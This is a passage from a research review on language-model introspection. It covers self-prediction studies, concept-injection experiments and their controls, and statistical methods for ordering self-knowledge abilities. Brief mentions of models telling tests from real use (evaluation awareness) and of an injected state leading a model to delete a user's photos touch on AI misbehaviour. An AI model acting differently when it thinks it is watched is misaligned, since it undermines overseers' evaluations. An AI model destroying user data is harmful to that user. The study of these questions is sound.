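*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) revisits the comparison between self-trained and outside predictors with more varied behavior. An AI agent searched real conversations for odd responses and edited the prompts to find their causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of computer code in 26 of 30 attempts. After the agent renamed the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts.

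The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether such an edit would change a response. Each model learned from about 24,000 examples of its own behavior, and a separate copy learned from the same number of examples of the other model's behavior. On roughly 1,400 to 1,500 new cases per model, neither predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversations, did about as well as both.

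This is good evidence that training models to predict their own behavior doesn't always give them an advantage over outsiders. It is only weak evidence about larger models, since both models tested had only 8 billion parameters, and the weakest model in Binder and colleagues' study had almost no advantage either. Belinda Li and colleagues did find privileged access in the same two models when the task was only to determine whether a hint had changed an answer. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that a model needs far more examples to use private information when the behavior is varied.

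### What would reconcile the results

The simplest way to reconcile these results is to suppose that models have some real self-knowledge, but not much. The self-advantage in explanations is small, and Blandfort and Pawar's results are consistent with a small one too. After they accounted for how other models behaved, a model's own predictions still added a little information, mainly about demographic bias and giving in to users. That information might come from self-knowledge or from reading the questions carefully.

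The kind of behavior probably also matters. Binder and colleagues' models beat outsiders at predicting a letter of a short answer but not at predicting whether they would back down, so differences between laboratories or models can't explain that contrast. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a network contains information about its next answer while it reads the prompt, and that training can teach the model to report it. The information from reading one prompt would not include how often the model backs down across hundreds of conversations. Researchers could test whether this explains the contrast by having the same models predict both single answers and overall rates, and comparing them with the same outsiders.

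The choice of control could also produce some of the disagreement. A control very different from the model makes the model's self-knowledge look greater, while a near-identical copy leaves almost no room for an advantage. Researchers could avoid both problems by changing one copy's behavior, as Binder and colleagues did with GPT-4o, and giving an unchanged copy the same 1,000 training examples to read. If the changed copy predicted its new behavior better than the unchanged copy did, its advantage would be hard to explain by general knowledge of AI systems or by the copies' earlier similarity.

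## Whether models detect changes to their internal states

A model's report about its internal state is harder to check than a prediction about its behavior, because researchers have to know what the state was. They can address this by putting a known state into the model and then asking the model about it.

### Concept injection

Lindsey tested whether nine Claude models could detect changes to their internal states, using a method called *concept injection*. To find the pattern of activity that stands for "dust", for example, Lindsey asked a model to talk about dust, recorded its internal activity just before it replied, and subtracted the average activity for other words. Lindsey then multiplied the result by a chosen strength and added it to one layer of the network while the model read and answered a different prompt. In that prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject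 "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and noticed the injection before mentioning the concept. The last condition matters because an injection also makes a model more likely to talk about the concept. In one trial, a model denied detecting anything, described its state as feeling like "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought, which it had probably inferred from its own answer.

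With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, succeeded in about 20 percent of trials. The controls rule out several simple explanations:

- The released models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.
- Injections didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions that it normally answered with no.
- Opus 4.1 still detected 18 percent of injections when the prompt let it talk about any concept it liked after saying no. So it wasn't saying yes just to be able to mention the concept.
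- Random patterns worked less well. Even at four times the usual strength, Opus 4.1 noticed only nine in 100.

This is good evidence that injections sometimes cause correct reports, but weak evidence that more capable models detect injections better. Success among the other seven models did not closely follow capability, and some variants trained to avoid refusals did better than the released versions.

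### Replications and mechanisms

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, repeated the experiment with an open Qwen model of 32 billion parameters. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first turn of a conversation and asked about it afterwards, so the model could detect it only from traces left in its stored activity.

At first the model seemed unable to detect an injection, which raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, an injection raised the probability from 0.8 to 39.9 percent. The signal was also much stronger inside the network than in the answer, peaking a few layers before the end and then fading.

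The result depends heavily on the prompt, and adding explanation does not always help. Across 24 prompts, accuracy ranged from 50 to 84 percent, and the best prompt combined a vague question with meaningless filler text. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75 to 38 percent. Injections also shifted answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. Part of the effect may therefore come from injections making the model less confident in answering "no".

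*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced the detection of injected concepts in Gemma 3 27B to two groups of features. *Gate* features push the model toward answering no. Injecting a concept activates *evidence carriers* in earlier layers, and these carriers suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but the carriers act on the same set of gates.

Before post-training, this circuit was absent, and the model claimed to detect a thought about 40 percent of the time whether or not there was one. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the detection rate first exceeded the false alarm rate after training on preferences between answers. When the researchers shuffled the preferences, that gap disappeared. But post-training also hides the ability. Removing the pattern of activity that drives refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 11 to 64 percent and its false alarm rate from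 zero to 7 percent.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activity of eight other open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked whether anything had changed. None answered better than chance. One Qwen model gave the same answer on every usable trial but was less confident after a real change, so its confidence carried some information that its yes-or-no answer did not.

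### Saying yes to everything

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found a serious problem with asking small models yes-or-no questions. They injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B at 40 combinations of layer and strength, and asked whether it had detected an injected thought. They also asked questions whose true answer is no, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. For both kinds of question, they measured how far each injection moved the model toward "yes".

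The shifts on the two kinds of question had a correlation of .999 and an average difference of almost exactly zero, so they were nearly equal in size. The injections made the model more inclined to say yes to any question. The matching shifts contradict the conclusion in an appendix to the paper that the yes answers show real sensitivity to the injection.

Researchers can't detect this bias from trials without an injection. Suppose a model never says yes without an injection, but an injection makes it say yes to any question 40 percent of the time. It would have a 40 percent hit rate and no false alarms, so its sensitivity under signal-detection theory would be high even though it had detected nothing. Researchers have to ask the control questions during the injection, as Lindsey did. Opus 4.1 passed that check, so the bias in Llama doesn't explain Lindsey's result.

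Hahami and colleagues asked the model where a concept had been injected, so a general push toward "yes" wouldn't favor any answer. The model reads several numbered sentences, with a concept injected into one of them, and completes the phrase "The sentence with the injected thought is SENTENCE". The researchers injected the concept into each sentence in turn, so a model that always chose the same number would score at chance.

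A model might still pick the altered sentence whatever the question. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested for this in eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They disturbed a model's internal activity for one of two sentences with meaningless noise, then asked the model which sentence was disturbed. With enough noise, every model was right at least about 80 percent of the time, and most reached 100 percent. They also asked ordinary questions, such as which sentence was about animals. If the noise simply attracted answers, the models would have failed these questions when the noise was on the wrong sentence. Every model had a range of noise levels at which it could locate the noise and still answer over 95 percent of the ordinary questions correctly.

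Locating a disturbance is easier in one respect than detecting one, because the question already implies that a disturbance occurred. A model could pass the location test by picking the oddest sentence, even if it couldn't tell whether anything had happened.

### Peak and average accuracy

Hahami and colleagues tested three Llama models and three Gemma models. Their results for Llama could support opposite accounts of how the ability develops:

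| Llama model | Best setting, five sentences (chance 20%) | Best setting, ten sentences (chance 10%) | Average over all settings, ten sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 20% or less | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| 3 billion | about 65% | 100% | 14.4% |
| 8 billion | about 88% | 100% | 16.8% |

The ability is missing at 1 billion parameters and clearly present at 3 billion when models are scored at their best setting, but it barely exists at any of these sizes and grows slowly when their scores are averaged across settings. The same answers can produce both results. Suppose researchers test a model at 40 combinations of layer and strength. If it finds the sentence every time at two of them and guesses at the other 38, its peak is 100 percent and its average is 14.5 percent, almost exactly the figures for the 3-billion-parameter model.

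The average understates the ability because some settings make success nearly impossible. The model answers at the end of the prompt, so later layers have to carry information there from the altered sentence. If the injection is in the last layer, no later layer can do this. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), an earlier study, found that models could tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection only when the injection was in an early layer. Testing more late layers will therefore lower the average without revealing anything about the model.

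The same injection strength can also disturb one model much more than another. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, calculated that an injection of strength 5 in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B was about twice the size of the typical activity there. Averaging over a fixed list of strengths can therefore favor some models over others.

Using the peak gives models with more layers more chances at a lucky result, as with the probes for evaluation awareness, although luck can't explain a rise from 20 to 88 percent. The two larger models also have higher peaks with ten sentences than with five, though ten should be harder. The two versions differed in wording, strengths and number of trials, so peaks from different experiments aren't comparable. The rise in the peak is still the better evidence here that the larger models have an ability the smallest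 lacks. But it shows that they have it under favorable conditions, which is much less than the word "emergence" suggests.

Rubin and colleagues handled both problems better by scaling each injection to the model's own activity and, in part of their analysis, choosing the best setting on some trials and scoring it on others. They tested Olmo 3 32B over the course of its training on picking out the altered sentence from nine, where chance is 11.1 percent. They also trained a probe to find the altered sentence from the network's activity at the point where the model answers.

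| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe did better than chance even on an untrained network, because any network of this design carries traces of a disturbance forward. The probe's success therefore shouldn't count as a step on a developmental scale, since an untrained network would then qualify as having self-knowledge. This holds even though the gap between the probe's results and the model's reports looks like the gap between what children's gaze shows and what they say.

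The model's own answers are more informative. They show that it can learn to locate an injection without post-training, though its accuracy depends on the setting. When the researchers injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0, keeping the relative strength and questions the same, the finished base model scored 37.7 percent.

Together with the earlier results for Olmo 3.1, this suggests that Olmo models can locate a disturbance before they can reliably report whether one occurred. The question format may partly explain this order. Fornasiere and colleagues found that preference training made Olmo 3.1 less likely to answer yes when uncertain, without reducing its sensitivity. Fewer false alarms after that stage could therefore partly reflect this shift toward answering no.

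### Teaching a small model to pass

Hahami and colleagues then trained the Llama models to locate injections. Each example contained ten sentences, with an injection in one of them, and the model learned to give that sentence's number. The researchers varied the injection layer between examples and tested the models on 50 concepts left out of training. The smallest model's average accuracy rose from 9.6 to 60.6 percent, and it reached 100 percent in its best setting.

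The larger models improved less, to 34.7 percent at 3 billion parameters and 28.3 percent at 8 billion. This reversal probably arose because the training injections went into layers 0 to 15, while the tests covered all the layers of each model. Those 16 layers are the whole of the smallest model but only the first half of the largest.

Other models have learned to report injections even more reliably. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), the best of seven trained models detected 95.5 percent of injections of unfamiliar concepts and named the concept in 71.2 percent, with no false alarms.

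If a small model can be taught to pass a test in the battery, the network contains the information and can learn to put it into words. Its failure before training then doesn't show that it was too small. But training may teach little more than the test, as it seems to have done with the pigeons that learned to peck at marks on their bodies.

A related task that the model wasn't trained on can help separate these possibilities. After training, the smallest Llama model's average accuracy at comparing the strength of two injections rose from 30.2 to 52.2 percent. Hahami and colleagues treat this as evidence that the model learned something general, but guessing would score 50 percent, so the average only rose from below chance to about chance. Accuracy at the best setting rose from 49.9 to 100 percent, which is better evidence of transfer but again depends on picking the best result.

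In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) found that a model can fail to identify an injected state even when it has large effects on the model's behavior. With a pattern derived from descriptions of pain injected, Qwen2.5 32B chose to delete a user's photographs rather than turn on a desk lamp in at least 80 percent of trials, compared with at most 29 percent under a sadness pattern. Yet when asked what had changed, it never named pain in 2,880 trials with an injection. Ferrara then trained two smaller models to report injected states, and they were right on every new task. But models trained on some states and tested on others mostly reported nothing or named a similar state from their training.

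Researchers who test whether models detect injections therefore have to report how much relevant training each model may have had. They could also count the training examples each model needs before it passes. If larger models needed fewer, that would be evidence that they were readier to learn the task, which a single test before or after training can't show.

### Detecting an anomaly or monitoring oneself

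Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether a correct "yes" shows that a model monitors its own states, even when the answer isn't due to a bias toward "yes". In Lindsey's experiment, "my internal activity was altered" and "something is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials, so a model that could tell only that something was unusual would get the same score as one that monitored its own states.

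They separated the two with a third kind of trial, in which they injected nothing but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it. When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B could report only an injected thought or nothing, they did well on Lindsey's original comparison but often called the manipulated prompts injections, an understandable mistake because neither option fit.

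In the fairer test, the models had to identify whether their prompt had been manipulated, their internal activity had been altered, or neither. Llama was close to chance and tended to report altered activity. Qwen mostly reported no intervention. Gemma 3 27B also passed Lindsey's version and failed this one. This is good evidence that these models' reports don't specifically track changes to their internal activity. Nobody has shown the same for Claude, which Singh and colleagues couldn't test because the experiment requires access to the model's internals.

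Lindsey had found that Claude models could correctly copy a sentence while reporting a different concept injected over the same words, so they didn't simply mistake the injection for text. But this doesn't answer Singh and colleagues, because a model could tell an injected concept from the text and still be unable to tell it from a concept that the prompt had made prominent.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reached a related conclusion by studying wrong guesses. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen 3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen detected 54 percent of injections and Llama 32 percent, but neither named the right concept more than 14 percent of the time. "Apple" made up 75 percent of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess.

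If the models had partial information about the concept, their wrong guesses should have resembled it. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect something odd but can't identify it, so they guess. They think a correct name comes later, once the injection has pushed the model into talking about the concept. This fits the timing of Qwen's guesses. Wrong ones came about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to answer, it detected about as many injections, but it mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was in later layers.

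Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found some counterevidence. Their model could often pick the injected concept from a list of nine, even though the injection had ended before the question. It picked "programming" nearly every time that concept was injected, but never "cats" or "bread" when they were. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection's effects may persist and make the concept's name more likely, without the model recognizing that the concept was injected.

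In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, Qwen's apparent detection of injections was partly a bias toward answering yes. At many layers, it was as likely to say yes when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. They therefore concentrated on layers where it said yes more often about itself. At one of these, it still said in 29 percent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16 percent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked whether it had received an injection, so it has some sensitivity to injections, but less than the detection rate alone implies.

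In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that noticing an anomaly counts as introspection if the anomaly is internal, causes the report, and doesn't just make the model say the reported word. They injected a concept at one of ten positions, or at none, in models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and asked each model to give the position or answer "none". One group of attention heads affected whether the model reported a change, and another helped select the position. Removing the first group's effect suppressed reports even when the second group still carried information about the position.

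This separation shows that the report isn't a simple echo of the injection, but it doesn't show self-monitoring in Singh and colleagues' sense, which requires the network to represent its own state as a state. Even a fire alarm panel, which doesn't monitor itself in this sense, has separate parts for sounding the alarm and showing which room the smoke is in.

Zou and colleagues also found that random patterns of the same size left accuracy below chance, which counts against the idea that any disturbance would produce accurate answers. Yet the models Fornasiere and colleagues tested could locate meaningless noise almost perfectly. That noise affected every layer and whole sentences, so it may have been easier to notice. Models evidently respond to some disturbances and not others, but neither experiment tested whether they could tell an internal change from an odd prompt.

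Noticing an anomaly is still a modest form of self-knowledge. The prompt in these tests is the same with or without an injection, so someone who reads only the prompt can't tell whether there was one. A model that correctly reports a change before its own answer reveals it has information that this reader lacks, even if it can't say what changed or where the change came from.

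## The cases compared, and how a ladder for models would be scored

A child, an animal or a language model can pass most of the tests described so far without the ability being tested. For each test, the table lists the easiest way to do this and the control that detects it.

| Test | Meant to show | Cheapest way to pass without it | Control that exposes it | Order tested in the same individuals? |
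|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror mark test | Recognizing one's own body | Feeling the mark, or trained touching | A mark nobody can feel; no mirror | Yes, in 28 toddlers, but only two failed it |
| Five-step theory-of-mind scale | Understanding other minds | Repeating the answer just named | Paired tasks that share a format | Yes, in several countries |
| Infants' looking | Expecting people to act on false beliefs | Looking to the same side as before | Two versions with opposite right answers | Rarely |
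| "Do you know what is in the box?" | Knowing one's own ignorance | Saying "no" when nothing comes to mind | Showing two toys, then hiding one | Yes, in 92 children |
| False-belief passages | Tracking a character's belief | Favoring the original place after "thinks" | True-belief versions | Partly, during one model's training |
| Recognizing one's own text | Knowing what one wrote | Claiming the better text | Rival texts of equal quality | No |
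| Telling tests from real use | Knowing one's situation | Spotting exam formatting | Real requests in exam format | No |
| Predicting one's tendencies | Knowing one's dispositions | Describing AI systems in general | The generic-subject control | No |
| Concept injection | Detecting a change in one's internal state | Saying "yes" to everything | Unrelated questions during the injection | Partly, during training |

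Nearly all the good evidence about order comes from children. Such evidence should be easier to collect from models, because every model can take every test many times without getting bored or remembering the last question.

### How models differ from children

A model that fails a test may only lack practice, which researchers can check by retraining it. The smallest Llama model couldn't locate an injected concept until Hahami and colleagues trained it to. Researchers can also use retraining to test whether one rung of the ladder depends on another. They could teach one copy of a model the earlier ability, teach a second copy something unrelated, and count how many examples each copy then needs to learn the later ability.

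Training text also includes descriptions of the tests, such as the Sally-Anne task and the mirror test, and newer models' training text may describe concept injection too. A newer model could therefore beat an older one partly because it was trained on the older one's published results. New questions help, but it is safer to compare models trained on the same text, such as the Pythia family.

Models may also gain late abilities before early ones. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested 12 abilities in 230 models that accept images, grouping the abilities by the stage at which children acquire them. The models did better on the late abilities. GPT-4o scored 97 percent on using tools but 53 percent on object permanence, the knowledge that hidden things still exist, which children have as infants. People scored 92 and 88 percent on the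 same two abilities. Larger models did worse than smaller ones at seeing a scene from someone else's viewpoint. The comparison with infants is loose, since a model has to read a question and interpret a picture or film before it can show object permanence. But researchers can't assume that models will gain abilities in the same order as children.

Models may still acquire skills in a consistent order of their own. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested ten models from four families on 91 small tasks, such as copying a word or naming a country's capital. Using about 20 checkpoints of each model, they recorded when its accuracy on each task first exceeded 80 percent. They then compared the order in which each pair of models reached that mark. The average correlation was .81 and the lowest was .64, even when the models had been trained on different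 text. This is the best evidence so far that a ladder for models is possible, though none of the tasks concerned self-knowledge.

Some of the tasks combined simpler ones, such as changing "run" to "running" and then writing it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the combined task no earlier than its parts. This is weak evidence that the combined task depends on its parts, because exact-match scoring makes two steps harder than one anyway. In 19 cases models learned the combined task before one of its parts, and in three they learned it before both, so a model doesn't always need to pass the tests for the parts first.

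The agreement between models also depended on the pass mark, and fell substantially when Liu and colleagues used a fraction of each model's own best score instead of a fixed percentage. A weak model can reach that fraction early without being good at the task.

### Questions and their twins

A ladder of self-knowledge for models could have five rungs. Each question about the model would have a *twin*, a question as similar as possible but not about the model.

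| Rung | Question about the model | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Facts | Can you open a web page in this conversation? | Can a system with this description open one? |
| 2. Knowledge | Will you get this question right? | Will another model with the same average score get it right? |
| 3. Next answer | Would your reply begin with a vowel? | Would that other model's reply begin with a vowel? |
| 4. Tendencies | Do you give in to users more often about law or about chemistry? | Do AI assistants in general? |
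| 5. Internal change | Which of these two sentences did we read to you with your activity altered? | Which of these two sentences has an out-of-place word in it? |

The order of the rungs is only a prediction. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing earns 50 percent on every rung, which avoids the unequal chance levels that Perner criticized. Each rung would also need several formats, including a reversed version and an open question with its own chance level. A model that passes in only one format probably hasn't reached the rung.

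On rungs 2 to 4, the right answer depends on the model. To stop a model from scoring well on rung 2 by always predicting success, researchers would have to choose a separate set of questions for each model, half of which it answers correctly. They would also have to choose prompts so that half of each model's replies begin with a vowel.

Li, Gao and colleagues used a different kind of twin, altering the pictures for 45 questions to reverse the correct answer while keeping the wording the same. Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered versions, which suggests that they were relying on familiar patterns. A good battery would include both reversed twins, which can reveal such shortcuts, and twins without the self, which can reveal knowledge that isn't about the model.

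Researchers would give the battery to several sizes of one model family and to checkpoints of each size, repeating the training with different random seeds where resources allow. They would record the probability of the right answer as well as whether the model passed. They would publish the pass mark and the predicted order before testing anything.

### A worked example

Suppose six models in one family, labeled A (the smallest) to F (the largest), each answer 100 questions per rung. These invented scores are percentages.

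| Model | 1. Facts | 2. Knowledge | 3. Next answer | 4. Tendencies | 5. Internal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68 | 54 | 66 | 52 | 50 |
| B | 78 | 62 | 67 | 50 | 66 |
| C | 82 | 76 | 64 | 68 | 53 |
| D | 84 | 79 | 77 | 63 | 67 |
| E | 90 | 81 | 78 | 76 | 64 |
| F | 92 | 88 | 80 | 79 | 77 |

With a pass mark of 75, A passes no rungs, B passes the first, C the first two, and so on up to F, which passes all five. All 30 results fit the predicted order, so reproducibility is 1.00.

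With a pass mark of 65, A passes rungs 1 and 3, B passes 1, 3 and 5, C passes 1, 2 and 4, and D passes everything except 4. For every model to fit the order, one result would have to change for A, two for B, one for C and one for D. That is five of the 30 results, so reproducibility falls to .83.

At this lower mark, five models pass rung 3 but only four pass rung 2, so a researcher might decide that rung 3 comes first. Swapping the two rungs leaves only three results out of place and raises reproducibility to .90, the conventional minimum.

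| Pass mark and order | Results out of place | Reproducibility | Chance reproducibility | Index of consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75, predicted order | 0 | 1.00 | .89 | 1.00 |
| 65, predicted order | 5 | .83 | .88 | −.33 |
| 65, rungs 2 and 3 swapped | 3 | .90 | .89 | .08 |

The same 600 answers per rung could therefore support a perfect ladder, no ladder, or a barely acceptable one with its rungs in a different order. The last is hardly more orderly than a set of unrelated tests would be, as measured by the index of consistency.

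Neither pass mark is clearly right. With 100 questions, a score near 65 percent has a standard error of almost five points, and ten of the 30 scores are within three points of 65, so luck decides many of those results. The perfect pattern is fragile too, because six scores are only one to three points above 75, and with new questions at least one of them would probably fall below it. If E slipped from 78 to 74 on rung 3 but still passed rung 4, the pattern would no longer be perfect. Fixing the mark in advance prevents researchers from choosing the one that gives the best pattern, but they should still report how the result changes over a range of marks.

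### General ability can produce a perfect ladder

If the five rungs were unrelated, six models with the same numbers of passes as in the first analysis would form a perfect pattern only once in 225 times. A perfect pattern would therefore be good evidence that the rungs are connected, though the connection could simply be that larger models are better at everything.

Suppose the rungs were spelling, long division, chess, Portuguese grammar and tax law, all tested with open questions whose answers a model can't guess, and that success depended only on one general ability. On the Rasch scale, the five subjects have difficulties of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the six models have abilities of 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 5.5. Each model would then get about 62 percent on the hardest subject below its level and 38 percent on the next one up. With 100 questions per subject and a pass mark of 50 percent,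 the models would form a perfect Guttman pattern more than nine times in ten, even though chess is not a step toward Portuguese grammar.

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of .73, and .68 even between benchmarks from different categories. Several analyses have computed the single combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. It accounted for 75 percent of the variation among 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and 79 percent among frontier models in *One Capability or Many?* (2026). *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 percent, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks, and cites 66 percent for a sample of 591 models.

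One factor isn't always enough to explain differences in models' scores. Burnell, Hao and Conway (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three in an early sample of 29 models: reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling. The differences that remain after removing general ability may also have nothing to do with a specific skill. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the largest pattern after general capability mostly reflects whether a model is one of Anthropic's Claude models. A self-knowledge factor would have to be distinguishable from the effects of a company's style of training.

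This is why each question on the ladder needs a twin. If the six models also passed one more twin with each increase in size, their perfect ladder would not be evidence of self-knowledge in particular. The useful evidence would be a gap in scores between each question and its twin that widens as models grow. For example, if F beat E by 13 points on detecting internal changes but by only one point on finding out-of-place words, general ability would be a poor explanation.

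Researchers should compare these gains in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, because percentage points can understate growth when scores are near 100 percent. A rise from 85 to 95 percent is about three times as large in log-odds as one from 50 to 60 percent, because it removes two thirds of the remaining errors.

A twin can also be a poor match for the original question. If it is harder to read, the gap will look like self-knowledge. If a model answers the twin by considering itself, as with the generic-subject control, the gap will understate its self-knowledge. Researchers could check for the first problem by giving both versions to people or to an unrelated model, and the two should prove about equally hard.

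### Item-response models with a guessing floor

The basic Rasch formula assumes that a model with very low ability will almost never be right. On a multiple-choice test, it will be right by guessing. A third quantity, the *guessing floor* g, corrects for this:

P = g + (1 − g) × exp(a − d) / (1 + exp(a − d))

With two options, the guessing floor g is .5, so a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 75 percent chance of answering correctly. Without the floor, a model that only guessed on a four-option test would appear to have an ability just 1.1 points below the difficulty of every question, however hard.

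Researchers can estimate the floor from the data, but this works badly on easy questions, because few weak test takers get them wrong. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) recommends fixing the floor at one divided by the number of options when more than about 90 percent of answers are correct, as will often happen on the lowest rungs of a ladder.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) fitted three versions of the formula to 102 models on translated math problems and to 103 models on translated MMLU questions. The first was the Rasch model. The second let questions differ in *discrimination*, or how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones, and the third added a guessing floor. Difficulty estimates were the most stable across languages, and discrimination estimates were the least stable. This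 favors a simple formula for a new ladder, with one difficulty per question and a fixed guessing floor.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful precedent for tracking development. The researchers used 102 models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of questions from six benchmarks, leaving out the models they wanted to study and those models' relatives. They held these values fixed and estimated the ability of 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six training runs. They chose the most informative questions for each checkpoint's level, so stronger checkpoints got harder questions. This produced smoother training curves than other short tests did.

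A ladder could likewise use a broad group of models to estimate the difficulties, then place one family's checkpoints on the scale. But Hofmann and colleagues also left out post-trained models, since they were studying the first stage of training. Difficulties estimated without post-trained models might be wrong for assistants, because companies have taught assistants what to say about themselves.

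*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) combines pass-fail and continuous scores in one analysis by counting a probability of .7 on the right option as .7 of a correct answer. This lets researchers include commercial models whose probabilities aren't available. The method assumes that both kinds of score measure the same thing, which is doubtful for a model that reasons before it answers. When Takayama and Shimizu combined results from two leaderboards, they found systematic differences in estimated ability between the two testing procedures.

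Asking one model the same question repeatedly reduces noise but doesn't add another test taker. Estimates of difficulty from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large human samples. The shortage of test takers is extreme for self-knowledge. Stanford AIMS Lab's results for the Situational Awareness Dataset cover 191,727 questions, but on average fewer than three models have answered each one, which is too few to estimate its difficulty.

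A single ability score can describe a model poorly even when the sample is very large. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1,348 models on 5,761 questions. Two versions of a Mistral model differed by only 17 correct answers in total. But on questions about humorous misspellings of names, one did about 30 points better when the right answer was A, and the other did about 35 points better when it was C. The researchers then estimated how much such preferences contributed to each model's score. When they removed this part, two other models, whose totals differed by 14 answers, moved hundreds of places in opposite directions in the ranking. On a ladder with many yes-or-no questions, "yes" therefore has to be the right answer half the time on every rung.

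### Questions whose difficulty shifts between families

A test can compare two groups only if each question measures the ability in the same way in both. *Position* (2025) calls this *measurement invariance* and argues that comparisons between people and language models are invalid without it. Comparisons between model families need it too. For instance, a question about which company trained the model is easy for any family whose post-training included the answer.

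Dhar and colleagues tested for such shifts between languages, and researchers could follow the same steps with families:

1. Estimate every question's difficulty separately in each family.
2. Choose as *anchors* the quarter of the questions whose rank in difficulty varies least between families.
3. Line up the two scales so that the anchors match.
4. Measure how far each remaining question has shifted, and test whether the shift is larger than chance would explain.

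Suppose the anchors are 0.5 points easier on the first family's scale than on the second's, and the question about the company is 2.0 points easier. After the scales are lined up, a difference of 1.5 points remains on the company question. If a model in the first family has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly, an equally able model in the second has an 18 percent chance, and this gap reflects what each company taught its models to say.

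The method depends on the anchors. If post-training has made nearly every question on the ladder easier for one family, the anchors have become easier too, and lining them up will hide the change. The twin questions, which are about other systems, make better anchors because a company has less reason to train its models on them.

Dhar and colleagues found that the instability between languages came from particular questions rather than whole languages. If the same is true across families, researchers could drop or rewrite the questions that shift most. But if dropping them also removes the gap between the ladder and its twins, the apparent self-knowledge came mostly from coaching.

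### Related models are not independent

Statistical tests usually treat test takers as independent, but models aren't, because they share training text, designs and sometimes parameters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random errors. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. The top rungs of a ladder, which only the best models reach, may therefore have the least independent evidence.

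If *n* models have an average correlation of *r*, they provide roughly as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Six models with an average correlation of .5 would count as about 1.7 independent models. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that classified software counted as about 1.6 by a similar calculation. That figure probably overstates how redundant the models were, since they would also have agreed whenever a package was obviously relevant.

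Shared errors are generally hard to separate from shared difficulty. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) fitted an item-response model to OpenAI's models alone. The models' errors seemed almost unrelated because the analysis treated any question they all missed as simply a hard one. As the researchers added models from other companies, more of the shared behavior became visible. Similarly, if a ladder were fitted to only one family, a quirk of that family's training would be mistaken for the natural difficulty of a rung. Researchers therefore need many families to estimate difficulty, even if they follow growth within one.

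Anthropologists have known about a version of this problem since 1889, when Francis Galton noted that societies with a shared history aren't independent cases. According to *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022), researchers in several fields first tried to solve it by choosing unrelated cases. To do the same with language models, researchers would have to know which models are related. The methods in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) distinguished related from unrelated pairs among 21 open models, which came from six separate training runs. *PhyloLM* (2024) reconstructs model families from the words models produce, so it also works on commercial models.

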